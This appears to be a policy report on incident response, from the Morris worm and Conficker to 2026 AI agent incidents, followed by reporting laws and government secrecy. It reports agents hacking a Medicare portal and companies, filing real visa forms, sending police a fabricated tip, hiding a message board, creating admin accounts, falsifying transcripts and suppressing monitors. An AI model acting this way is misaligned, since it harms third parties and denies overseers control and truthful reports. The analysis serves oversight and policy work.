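The usual estimate that the Morris worm infected 6,000 computers is based on a guess. On Thursday evening, two MIT officials told a television crew that there were 60,000 computers on the internet and that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000 computers. *With Microscope and Tweezers* calls the 10% "a pure guess". Reporters applied the 10% to all 60,000 computers and got 6,000.

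MIT may not have been typical, since other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. GAO found no official count. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections. This lower range has somewhat better support because it draws on more than one site, but it is still weak evidence because it relies on whoever chose to answer.

### The first Computer Emergency Response Team

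University researchers did most of the work of stopping the worm. The post-mortem meeting on November 8 reached that conclusion even though its host, the National Computer Security Center, was part of the National Security Agency. Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security* instead credits two scientists at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that had created Arpanet, with leading the response. That account draws on later recollections by one of them, William Scherlis, and records from 1988 suggest a smaller role. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) attributed the escape from catastrophe to "a few talented people" and the nature of this particular worm.

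DARPA then tried to make incident response less dependent on luck. On November 14, 12 days after the outbreak, its deputy director for research and the head of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute agreed to start a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) in Pittsburgh. DARPA announced the team on December 6, and it took its first emergency call that night, according to Claims Journal (2015).

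CERT had a coordinating staff of five and more than 100 outside specialists on call. It could recommend fixes but could not require anyone to install them. DARPA (1988) explained that no single organisation could employ enough experts for so many kinds of computer, so CERT's job was to connect them. Other countries and companies copied the model, and an international association of such teams later had 313 members in 68 countries. Scherlis thinks one central team would have failed because "nobody would trust that team sufficiently."

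### How Conficker received its orders

Conficker appeared on November 21, 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a fix for the Windows flaw that the worm exploited. One security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009.

Unlike the Morris worm, Conficker was built to take new orders. The infected machines formed a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that somebody can direct from a distance. They found their orders as follows:

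1. Every day, each infected computer used the same formula to generate a list of 250 domain names, the addresses that people use to reach websites.
2. The worm's author could use the formula to get the same list, register one of the names and put a server there.
3. The infected computers tried the names on the list. If they reached the author's server, they downloaded whatever file was waiting.
4. Each computer checked the file's digital signature and rejected any file not signed with a secret key, which presumably only the author had.

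This list changed daily, so defenders could not block it as easily as a single fixed address. The signature check also prevented them from registering a name on the list and using it to send the worm a command to delete itself.

Every copy of the worm contained the formula, so researchers extracted it and calculated the lists in advance. If they registered a name before the worm's author did, infected computers would contact a "sinkhole", a server that recorded which machines connected and gave them no orders.

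At first, a firm called Support Intelligence registered 500 domain names a day at its own expense, presumably 250 for each of the first two versions of Conficker. According to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), the companies that ran .com, .org and other general domains agreed in February 2009 to block the names themselves. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system, waived the registration fees and helped bring in national registries, the organisations that run domains such as China's .cn. This alliance became the Conficker Working Group.

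### From 250 names a day to 50,000

The author responded within weeks with a new version, Conficker C. Starting April 1, it would generate 50,000 domain names a day, spread across at least 110 general and national domains. Each infected computer would try 500 of the names, apparently to keep its traffic manageable. The table shows how the change affected the defenders.

| | Conficker A or B | Conficker C |
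|---|---|---|
| Names generated each day | 250 | 50,000 |
| Top-level domains involved | 5 for A, 8 for B | At least 110 |
| Names to block in a year | 91,250 | 18.25 million |
| Names each computer tried daily | 250 | 500 |
| Names left open each day if defenders blocked 99.9% | 0.25 (one every four days) | 50 |
| Computers that one open name could reach in a day | All of them | 1% |

The longer list also made it harder for the author to reach infected computers. Each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so it had a 1% chance of trying any particular one. If each computer chose its names at random, the author would need about 69 open names to reach half of the botnet in a day, since the chance of a computer missing all 69 is 0.99^69, or about 50%. But if defenders blocked 99.9% of the names, 50 would still be open, and the author could reach about 40% of the machines by registering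 them all.

Even in March, when the lists were shorter, the group failed to register two or three names in time, mainly through human mistakes, and some computers infected with the older versions downloaded Conficker C. Nearly a million had upgraded by the end of the episode.

The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to help. Some national registries would not block names without a court order, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Most cooperated, and on April 1 the group blocked every name.

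A week later the author got an update through anyway, because Conficker C could also pass files directly from one infected computer to another without using domain names. The author used this to install a program that sent spam and another that frightened people into buying fake antivirus software. Some members of the group suspected that the 50,000 names had been a decoy to keep them busy.

### What the Working Group achieved

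The fullest assessment is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), usually called the "Lessons Learned" report. The Department of Homeland Security commissioned it from an outside firm, but the report relies on interviews with 15 members of the Working Group, who also commented on a draft, so it is partly a self-assessment. The members were nevertheless blunt about their failures.

The members thought their biggest success was keeping the author from gaining control of the botnet. All but one of those who discussed the goal of preventing a major attack thought the group had at least partly achieved it. But the April update shows that the author could still direct some of the machines, and the Rendon Group concedes that the author did not seem to be trying very hard and may have been scared off by the publicity. Still, blocking the names cut off the main channel to millions of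 computers with the older versions, which could not use the direct method introduced in Conficker C.

Cleaning the infected computers went badly. Members called it an "absolute failure" or said they had "barely even touched" it. A year after the outbreak, between 5 and 13 million computers still had one of the worm's first two versions. Microsoft had released a fix and a removal tool, but the group could not make owners use them, and people with pirated copies of Windows often did not update. USB sticks reinfected some cleaned machines, including hospital equipment. Rodney Joffe, who later led the group, complained that laws against running programs on someone else's computer without permission also stopped defenders from releasing a cure. Those laws also protect owners, since a faulty cure could damage millions of machines.

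Microsoft later called the outcome "a partial win for the bad guys" but credited the group with laying the foundation for its later, more successful campaigns against botnets.

The members viewed the US government's role mostly unfavourably. One summed it up as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge." That is too strong, since the FBI attended the February meeting and the government funded SRI, a research institute whose analysis of the worm was important to the defence. But researchers had recognised the threat by January, and staff from US-CERT, the government's emergency team, joined the group's mailing list only in mid-March. Members also complained that they gave the government information and rarely received any in return. Some found their research copied without credit into classified briefings. In May 2009 President Obama criticised the federal response as disorganised.

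The members disagreed about what the government should have done instead. Several wanted it to pay for a few full-time staff, and everyone who discussed law enforcement wanted more of it. But some thought that if Washington had led the work, it would have politicised it and made foreign cooperation harder. Their concern was reasonable, since China's registry agreed fairly quickly to block the worm's domain names when a technical group asked.

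### Facing a system that can change its plans

Conficker offers some evidence about adaptive opponents because its author adapted, although the worm itself could not. Four days after the Working Group announced itself, a version appeared that could receive updates without the listed domain names. The author needed days or weeks to write each new version and then had to get it to the infected machines. An AI agent could change tactics by itself, perhaps within minutes, and different copies could try different tactics.

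The most effective method against Conficker was registering its domain names before the worm could use them. This was possible because every copy generated the names with a formula that defenders could run in advance. The same method would probably be the least effective against a rogue AI. Responders with a copy of the model could study its habits, but they couldn't calculate a complete list of the places where it might leave messages.

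Software fixes would still be worth installing in a rogue AI incident, because no intruder can use a flaw once it is fixed. But they would not end the incident the way they largely ended the Morris worm outbreak in 1988.

Bostic's advice to rename the compiler offers a better model, because it took away a tool the worm needed however it got in. An AI agent could probably find the renamed compiler or bring its own, but it could not as easily replace the chips it runs on or its access to a model. Responders could target those without having to guess the agent's next move, though they would miss small models on household machines.

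This dependence on powerful hardware could also make cleanup easier than it was with Conficker. Responders can phone a data centre's owner, who has a commercial reason to want stolen capacity back. The millions of people whose home computers Conficker infected had little reason to act, and many probably never knew. But each missed machine could matter more, because an AI copy left running could start spreading again without waiting for orders.

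Responders can disconnect networks without predicting the system's plans, but they have to do it early and completely. During the Morris worm, Milnet disconnected too late, and the sites that turned off only their mail left other routes open. Government-ordered internet shutdowns would be the same measure on a far larger scale. At any scale, responders need a way to communicate that does not depend on the network they are cutting.

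Responders also need to know who they are talking to. In 1988 Eichin and Rochlis wondered how anyone could tell that a fix signed by Bostic came from him and not from his "evil twin". By late March 2009 the Conficker Working Group's main mailing list had at least 300 members, and some feared that the worm's author was reading it. The group moved sensitive work to smaller lists and vetted people again. An AI agent that could write convincing messages and imitate voices would make both problems worse, so responders would have to exchange contact details and agree on ways to verify each other before an incident.

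Stamina was another weakness of the Working Group. Many members were volunteers who fitted the work around other jobs, on nights and weekends, and several described burnout. When asked whether they could have handled two threats like Conficker at once, one member said they would have found a way and another said "no chance". A third thought this had already happened, and that a criminal botnet called Zeus had grown so large partly because everyone was busy with Conficker.

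## Who must be told about an AI incident, and how fast

People whose computers were infected with the Morris worm or Conficker could look for the worm themselves. But when an AI agent misbehaves, its developer may hold the only clear record of what it did, and the people affected may know nothing until the developer contacts them. In 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all disclosed incidents weeks or months after they happened.

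### Disclosures by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

On June 18 an OpenAI model researching Australian healthcare costs got into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that pays government benefits. The model had found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting interface, without an account or password. It reached four Australian government systems in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing older tests after the Hugging Face break-in, and told Services Australia about four weeks later, on September 10.

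The known harm was small. The portal publishes health statistics, and OpenAI says its model reached only aggregate figures and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the model also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September (Novaknown, *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later*, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the model reached anyone's personal records.

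OpenAI reported the breach in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Someone read the email on September 11, but Services Australia waited until September 15 to tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and until September 22 to ask OpenAI for details. The government's own delays therefore lasted most of two weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal these delays. Albanese still blamed OpenAI, saying it had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

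OpenAI apologised on September 28. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company admits that it should have shared preliminary findings with the agencies sooner, instead of waiting to finish its investigation and give them a detailed account. Wanting to get the facts right is reasonable, but Services Australia could have closed the hole in its server after reading a single accurate paragraph.

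Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and only did so when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The three companies may have heard sooner.

Anthropic disclosed its incident without a reporter's prompting. It had told a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

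In July another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder while running a test on randomly selected websites. US authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). But Anthropic did not know about the tip for most of that time. The table separates the delay before discovery from the delay between discovery and reporting.

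| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it told those affected | Delay after the event | Delay after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | July 11 | July 20, by OpenAI's account | July 20 | 9 days | Same day |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | Mid-August | September 10 | 84 days | About 4 weeks |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 8 | More than 4 months for the first | Roughly 1–2 weeks |
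| Philadelphia police tip | July | Late September | Early October | 2–3 months | Roughly 1–2 weeks |

A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would shorten only the delays in the last column. Once Anthropic discovered its incident, it reported it faster than OpenAI had reported its own to Australia, but it took months to notice that its models were submitting forms to the authorities. Anthropic has since revised its evaluation process, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

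### The ten federal practices

On October 16, a week after Anthropic's disclosure, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices cover incident response from preparation to public reporting.

| Stage | Practices | Examples of what a developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Give agents only the access a task needs; expect them to find and exploit mistakes in the setup; run drills |
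| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Search for places where agents could leave notes for one another; avoid relying only on AI to watch AI |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Mitigating and shutting down undesired activity | Keep logs that agents can't alter; reconstruct what the agents did; end the activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before resuming | Find the root cause and fix the controls before restarting |
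| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | Share details of incidents and near-misses |

All ten are voluntary. NSA (2026) "strongly encourages" organisations to adopt them, which creates no legal duty.

The federal agencies' advice on detection goes against current practice. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The agencies also want developers to work with independent outside auditors. Some critics say OpenAI and Anthropic already rely too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't hire established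 incident response firms.

The agencies want each company to have a policy on when to take a model or test offline. The company would write down in advance how it will respond to particular scenarios, and would automate those responses. The decision of OpenAI's on-call staff to let the hacking test run on June 27 is a good argument for such a policy.

Johnson adds that the agencies want senior executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once someone has briefed them on the risks. This seems right for restarting, since OpenAI resumed its hacking tests too early in July. But waiting for an executive before pausing could be dangerous, particularly on a weekend. A company could let its staff or an automatic system stop a test immediately and leave only the restart to executives.

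**Notifying government.** Developers can tell NIST, the NSA and CISA about near-misses as well as incidents. Hoefer argues for including near-misses because a collection of them can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident reveals only what failed once. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a workshop in May, distinguishes continuing exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments from incident reporting, which is formal notification to a designated authority. The new federal channels are closer to the exchange, since no company has to use them.

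Officials may also receive more reports than they can investigate. According to Johnson, many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer. The practices call for each developer to score the severity of its incidents but leave the design of the scores to future work. Until a common scale exists, two companies could score the same event differently.

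The NSA's summary could add to the confusion because it describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", whereas the practices also cover incidents that affect nobody outside the company. A developer that relied on the summary might not report an agent that took over an internal server, as an OpenAI agent did in early July.

**Telling affected parties.** A developer should contact the people its agent has affected and also open a channel for outsiders to report incidents to it. Such a channel might have helped Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. Governments could use a similar channel to receive warnings. If Services Australia had published a monitored address for security reports, OpenAI would have had less excuse for writing to a general inbox.

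Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The scope of the guidance partly supports this objection, since its main audience is organisations that train or test agents. A developer can coordinate with a victim only after working out that its agent was responsible, which took nine days in July.

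In the agencies' defence, plenty of guidance already exists for victims of hacking, and much of it applies whoever the intruder is. But that guidance doesn't cover everything Hugging Face faced, such as commercial models that refused to read its logs and misleading text the agents had left. Advice on those two problems would have helped the company in the first hours, when OpenAI still had nothing to tell it.

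**Informing the public.** A frank public report helps other developers avoid the same failure, but it can also harm the company that writes it. Hoefer points out that such a report may record what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want those facts. OpenAI has reason to worry about this because its August report made public many of the warning signs that support California's lawsuit.

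### The White House demand for immediate disclosure

In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Fischer and Presta report that the companies committed to four layers of controls and audits. The accord is not legally binding, but *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump has called it "morally binding".

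Trump also set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon.

Anthropic told the task force about the visa applications and its other incidents on October 9. The task force responded the same day with a statement to all AI companies. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full text. The task force said companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. It called this process "not optional" and warned that the government would not tolerate late notification.

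The demand appears to have little legal force of its own. The statement calls disclosure a national security obligation and refers to a memorandum of understanding with the companies, but it cites no law. Federal officials generally need authority from Congress to impose a duty on private companies. Curi and colleagues also note that the statement did not make clear how the government would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be.

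A company might still hesitate to ignore it, because the task force's leaders have powers in their other jobs. The FTC, for instance, can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices.

The demand also doesn't define an incident or specify whether "immediately" means after the first odd signal or after the company understands what happened. On July 19 OpenAI had an alert about its own network and did not yet know of any connection with Hugging Face. An executive obeying the demand in good faith could have picked either July 19 or July 20.

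At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force assigned Michael to turn the demand into a working process. The task force wants early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. It is not a control incident under the federal definition because a person deliberately causes it, so Michael's system would cover more than the ten practices do.

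The same meeting started a 120-day period, ending around February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks, including "model control and accountability". According to a White House account that Stan cites, attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules.

By mid-November, Michael was still working on the reporting protocols with the companies, and the task force had softened its approach. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force advised federal agencies to limit, for at least the next 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Officials argued that existing standards for regulatory action may discourage companies from sharing information.

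The proposal only partly addresses Hoefer's worry about candid reports. The task force gave agencies advice, and each agency would have to adopt its own limits. Federal regulators also cannot promise that a state or a private plaintiff won't sue, and California sued OpenAI days after the task force met. A cautious lawyer might add that a promise of leniency could lapse after a year, while the company's written admission would stay in a government file.

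Some protection still seems worth offering for near-misses and incidents that harmed nobody, since the government may never hear of them otherwise. Protection is harder to justify when outsiders suffered damage, because a company could use a report to shield itself from the consequences of an event that the victims might have exposed anyway.

Congress could create a binding duty to report AI incidents, but it has not enacted the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report this kind of breakout. The nearest existing law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which will give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a substantial attack. Its detailed rule was still awaiting White House review on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting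 Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Once the rule takes effect, it will mainly require the organisation that suffers an attack to report it, so the developer whose agent caused the attack could choose not to.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

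- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

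The developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report.

The first three parts of the definition apply only after someone has died or been injured, or after enormous damage, so only the fourth can provide an early warning. Fischer and Presta call the definition narrow and conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

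New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. They shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition as California, according to Fischer and Presta. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a wider definition, which would have fitted the events of July 2026 much better. It also covered a model that acts autonomously without a user's request, if the event gives demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

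### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
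- serious harm to property or the environment.

A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines for a developer's first report: two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other kinds of serious harm. The developer can add details later. This two-stage approach would have suited the Medicare case, where OpenAI disclosed nothing until it could explain the whole incident.

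OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and had opened an investigation by mid-October. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Fischer and Presta explain that the break-in did not obviously cause any of the outcomes in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. The Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the EU market, so OpenAI might also argue that the research prototype isn't covered because it was never on sale in Europe. That argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, although the version in the test had fewer safeguards.

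### Applying the laws to Hugging Face and Medicare

California's fourth category is the closest match for the Hugging Face break-in. The agents kept an improvised message board and created administrator accounts for themselves, and investigators found small falsifications in some transcripts. The exception for tests might not apply, because ExploitGym was meant to elicit hacking skill, not deception of OpenAI. But California would also have to show that the agents used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls and that this demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In October, OpenAI reported that agents at the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, which may fit this category better than the break-in does.

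| Rule | Deadline | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Probably no duty: no known injuries, and the deception category is arguable | Probably no duty: no known injuries, and no clear sign that the model deceived OpenAI |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | No duty before 2027; afterwards much the same as California | Same |
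| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | No duty before 2027; afterwards much the same as California | Same |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the voluntary code | Unclear; OpenAI reported, and the AI Office is investigating | Probably no duty under the Act's own definition; arguable under the Commission's guidance |
| White House demand | "Immediately" | Came after the incident; the wording would cover it, with no stated penalty | Same |

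OpenAI would have missed all of these deadlines if they had applied to the Medicare intrusion, because it took about four weeks to report the activity after finding it.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's deadlines would have depended on when it discovered its models' involvement. OpenAI says it made the connection on July 20, which would have given it until July 23 under a 72-hour rule, July 25 under the EU code and August 4 in California. It announced its models' involvement on July 21, so it could easily have met all three deadlines. Reuters' sources say the discovery came on July 16. In that case, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 19, two days before the announcement, and the EU code's deadline would have fallen on the day of the announcement. A regulator would need OpenAI's internal messages and alert logs to decide between the two dates.

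## Secrecy after an incident, from atomic data to software embargoes

When a company gives its logs to a regulator, both must decide who else may read them. OpenAI, for instance, limited what METR's investigators could quote from its agents' reasoning. Governments can impose much stricter secrecy, but US law gives the government little power over a private company's own records.

### Classification, contracts and embargoes

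Classification is a legal status that a government gives to information. Contractual confidentiality comes from an agreement, such as the nondisclosure terms an AI developer sets for an outside evaluator. An embargo is an informal promise not to disclose information before a set time. In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately, and the two agree on a date to release the fix and the details together.

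| Kind of secrecy | Who can impose it | Whom it binds | Likely penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Government officials with specific authority | Mainly people to whom the government has given access | Loss of clearance, dismissal, prosecution |
| Contract | Any parties who agree to it | Only those parties | A lawsuit |
| Embargo | Nobody; the finder or coordinator asks for it | Nobody, legally | Exclusion from future warnings |

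People who share security warnings often mark them with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which the international association of emergency response teams maintains. The sender picks one of five labels:

- TLP:RED: only the individuals who received the message
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT: people in the recipient's organisation who need to know
- TLP:AMBER: the same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know
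- TLP:GREEN: the recipient's wider community, but not public channels
- TLP:CLEAR: anyone.

If a cloud provider warned Hugging Face about an intruding agent under TLP:AMBER, Hugging Face could alert customers at risk but could not post the warning online. TLP labels have no legal force of their own, but people follow them because those who don't stop receiving warnings.

A contract is enforceable, but only against those who signed it. Hugging Face could publish its account on July 16, before it knew whose agents had broken in, because no developer had asked it to promise silence. An agreement between two companies also can't cancel a legal duty to report.

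### When the US government can classify a company's incident

The main US rules on classification come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official may classify information only if all of these conditions hold:

- The official has "original classification authority", which the president gives to certain officials and which they can delegate in writing.
- The US government owns or controls the information, or somebody produced it by or for the government.
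- The information concerns a subject on the order's list.
- The official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

A serious AI incident could easily fit the list of subjects, which includes technological matters and weaknesses in infrastructure that relate to national security. But OpenAI's agents were running in the company's own test and the logs belonged to OpenAI, so no official could have classified them under the order while only OpenAI held them. An incident during work for the Pentagon would be different, because the company would have produced the information for the government.

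Contractors, licensees and grantees have a separate duty to protect any information they create that they believe needs classification, and to send it promptly to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Because the duty depends on what the contractor believes, a company's commercial accidents do not automatically fall under the order just because it sells AI to the government. Thirty days is also far too long in an emergency, given that the attack on Hugging Face lasted less than 58 hours.

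Sharing the logs with an intelligence agency would give the government only limited power to keep them secret. Suppose OpenAI had sent its logs to the NSA on July 20. The NSA could have classified its own analysis, especially if that analysis revealed how the agency tracks intruders. It could perhaps have classified its copy of the logs too, by arguing that the copy was now under government control. But OpenAI would still have had the originals, and handing over a copy would not by itself have stopped it from publishing them.

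If the NSA had then briefed OpenAI's staff on classified findings, the company would have had less freedom. The employees briefed would have had to sign nondisclosure agreements, and might later have found it hard to prove which facts they knew before the briefing. A company in this position would be wise to make a dated record of its own findings before any briefing.

The order also lets an official classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that no single fact does. A report on one near-miss might therefore stay unclassified while a table of 80 near-misses became secret. This could undermine near-miss reporting, because the main reason to collect the reports is to find the patterns such a table would show.

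The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or administrative error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. They must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. These are good rules for an AI incident that embarrasses both a company and its regulator, but outsiders can't easily enforce them. People with authorised access can challenge a classification internally, but everyone else usually has to sue for the records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and judges tend to defer to agencies on what would harm national security.

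### Atomic data and the Progressive case

Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, data on atomic weapons is "born secret", meaning that it is secret without anyone having to classify it. The Act defines "Restricted Data" to include all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, until the government releases it. Under the Act's wording, a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, without seeing any government files, would be holding Restricted Data.

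The government tried to enforce this idea in 1979 against The Progressive, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb works from published material, interviews and visits to weapons facilities. The magazine refused to remove the passages that the Department of Energy considered secret. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, barred it from publishing them. Warren feared that the article could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide.

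The injunction stopped one magazine from publishing facts that other people could find. During the case, a researcher found a report with sensitive weapon design details on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive published the article in its November issue. No appeals court ruled on the merits, so it is still unsettled whether the government can suppress data that a private citizen worked out independently.

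Congress would need to pass a new law to make AI incident data born secret, and for most incidents that law would be a bad idea. In 1946 the government controlled almost all work on the bomb, but the evidence of an AI incident is scattered among the developer, its cloud providers and the victims. Hugging Face reconstructed the agents' actions from its own records. Under a born-secret rule, its July 16 disclosure might have been a crime, and its staff might have needed security clearances to read the company's logs.

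A narrow rule would be easier to defend. It could cover the exact method a model used to defeat a safeguard that many developers use, at least until they had replaced the safeguard. Some of the most dangerous material might not need a new rule. If a rogue AI produced a workable design for a nuclear weapon, the design would presumably already be Restricted Data, because the Atomic Energy Act applies regardless of who produced it.

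### The Invention Secrecy Act

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can also impose secrecy on private inventors, but only if they apply for a patent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order normally lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. Anyone who deliberately violates an order faces up to two years in prison.

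In 1978 the NSA obtained a secrecy order against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied to patent an encryption device. The agency backed down within two months, after the university protested.

The Act applies only to inventions, so it could not cover an AI incident itself, but it might cover the remedy. A company that applied to patent a new way to detect rogue agents could receive an order not to tell other developers how it works. If the company never applied for a patent, it would remain free to share the method.

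If Congress wrote a secrecy law for AI incidents, the Invention Secrecy Act would be a better model than the Atomic Energy Act. It requires an agency to examine a specific document and renew its decision, and it lets a person who loses money seek payment. But it would suit an emergency poorly, since the patent office has months to review an application.

### The confidential White House framework

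The Trump administration has mostly relied on confidentiality with selected companies. In June 2026, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directed agencies to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for early government access. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order called for nondisclosure rules to protect the models but did not call for the framework itself to be secret.

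The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. On August 4, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the work as a search for secret safety measures and reported that lawmakers had criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy.

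The framework covers testing models before release and is not an emergency plan, but some of its reported terms would matter in an incident. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that sued for the text, summarises press reports that developers would hold a model in a high-security environment during the review, log all access and restrict their own employees' use of it. If the model later escaped, responders would want those access logs. The framework reportedly excludes open-source models.

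At first the administration gave almost no reasons for the secrecy. An unnamed White House official, referring to government documents in general, told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In mid-September the government gave Protect Democracy 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) judged them only "very partly" revealing.

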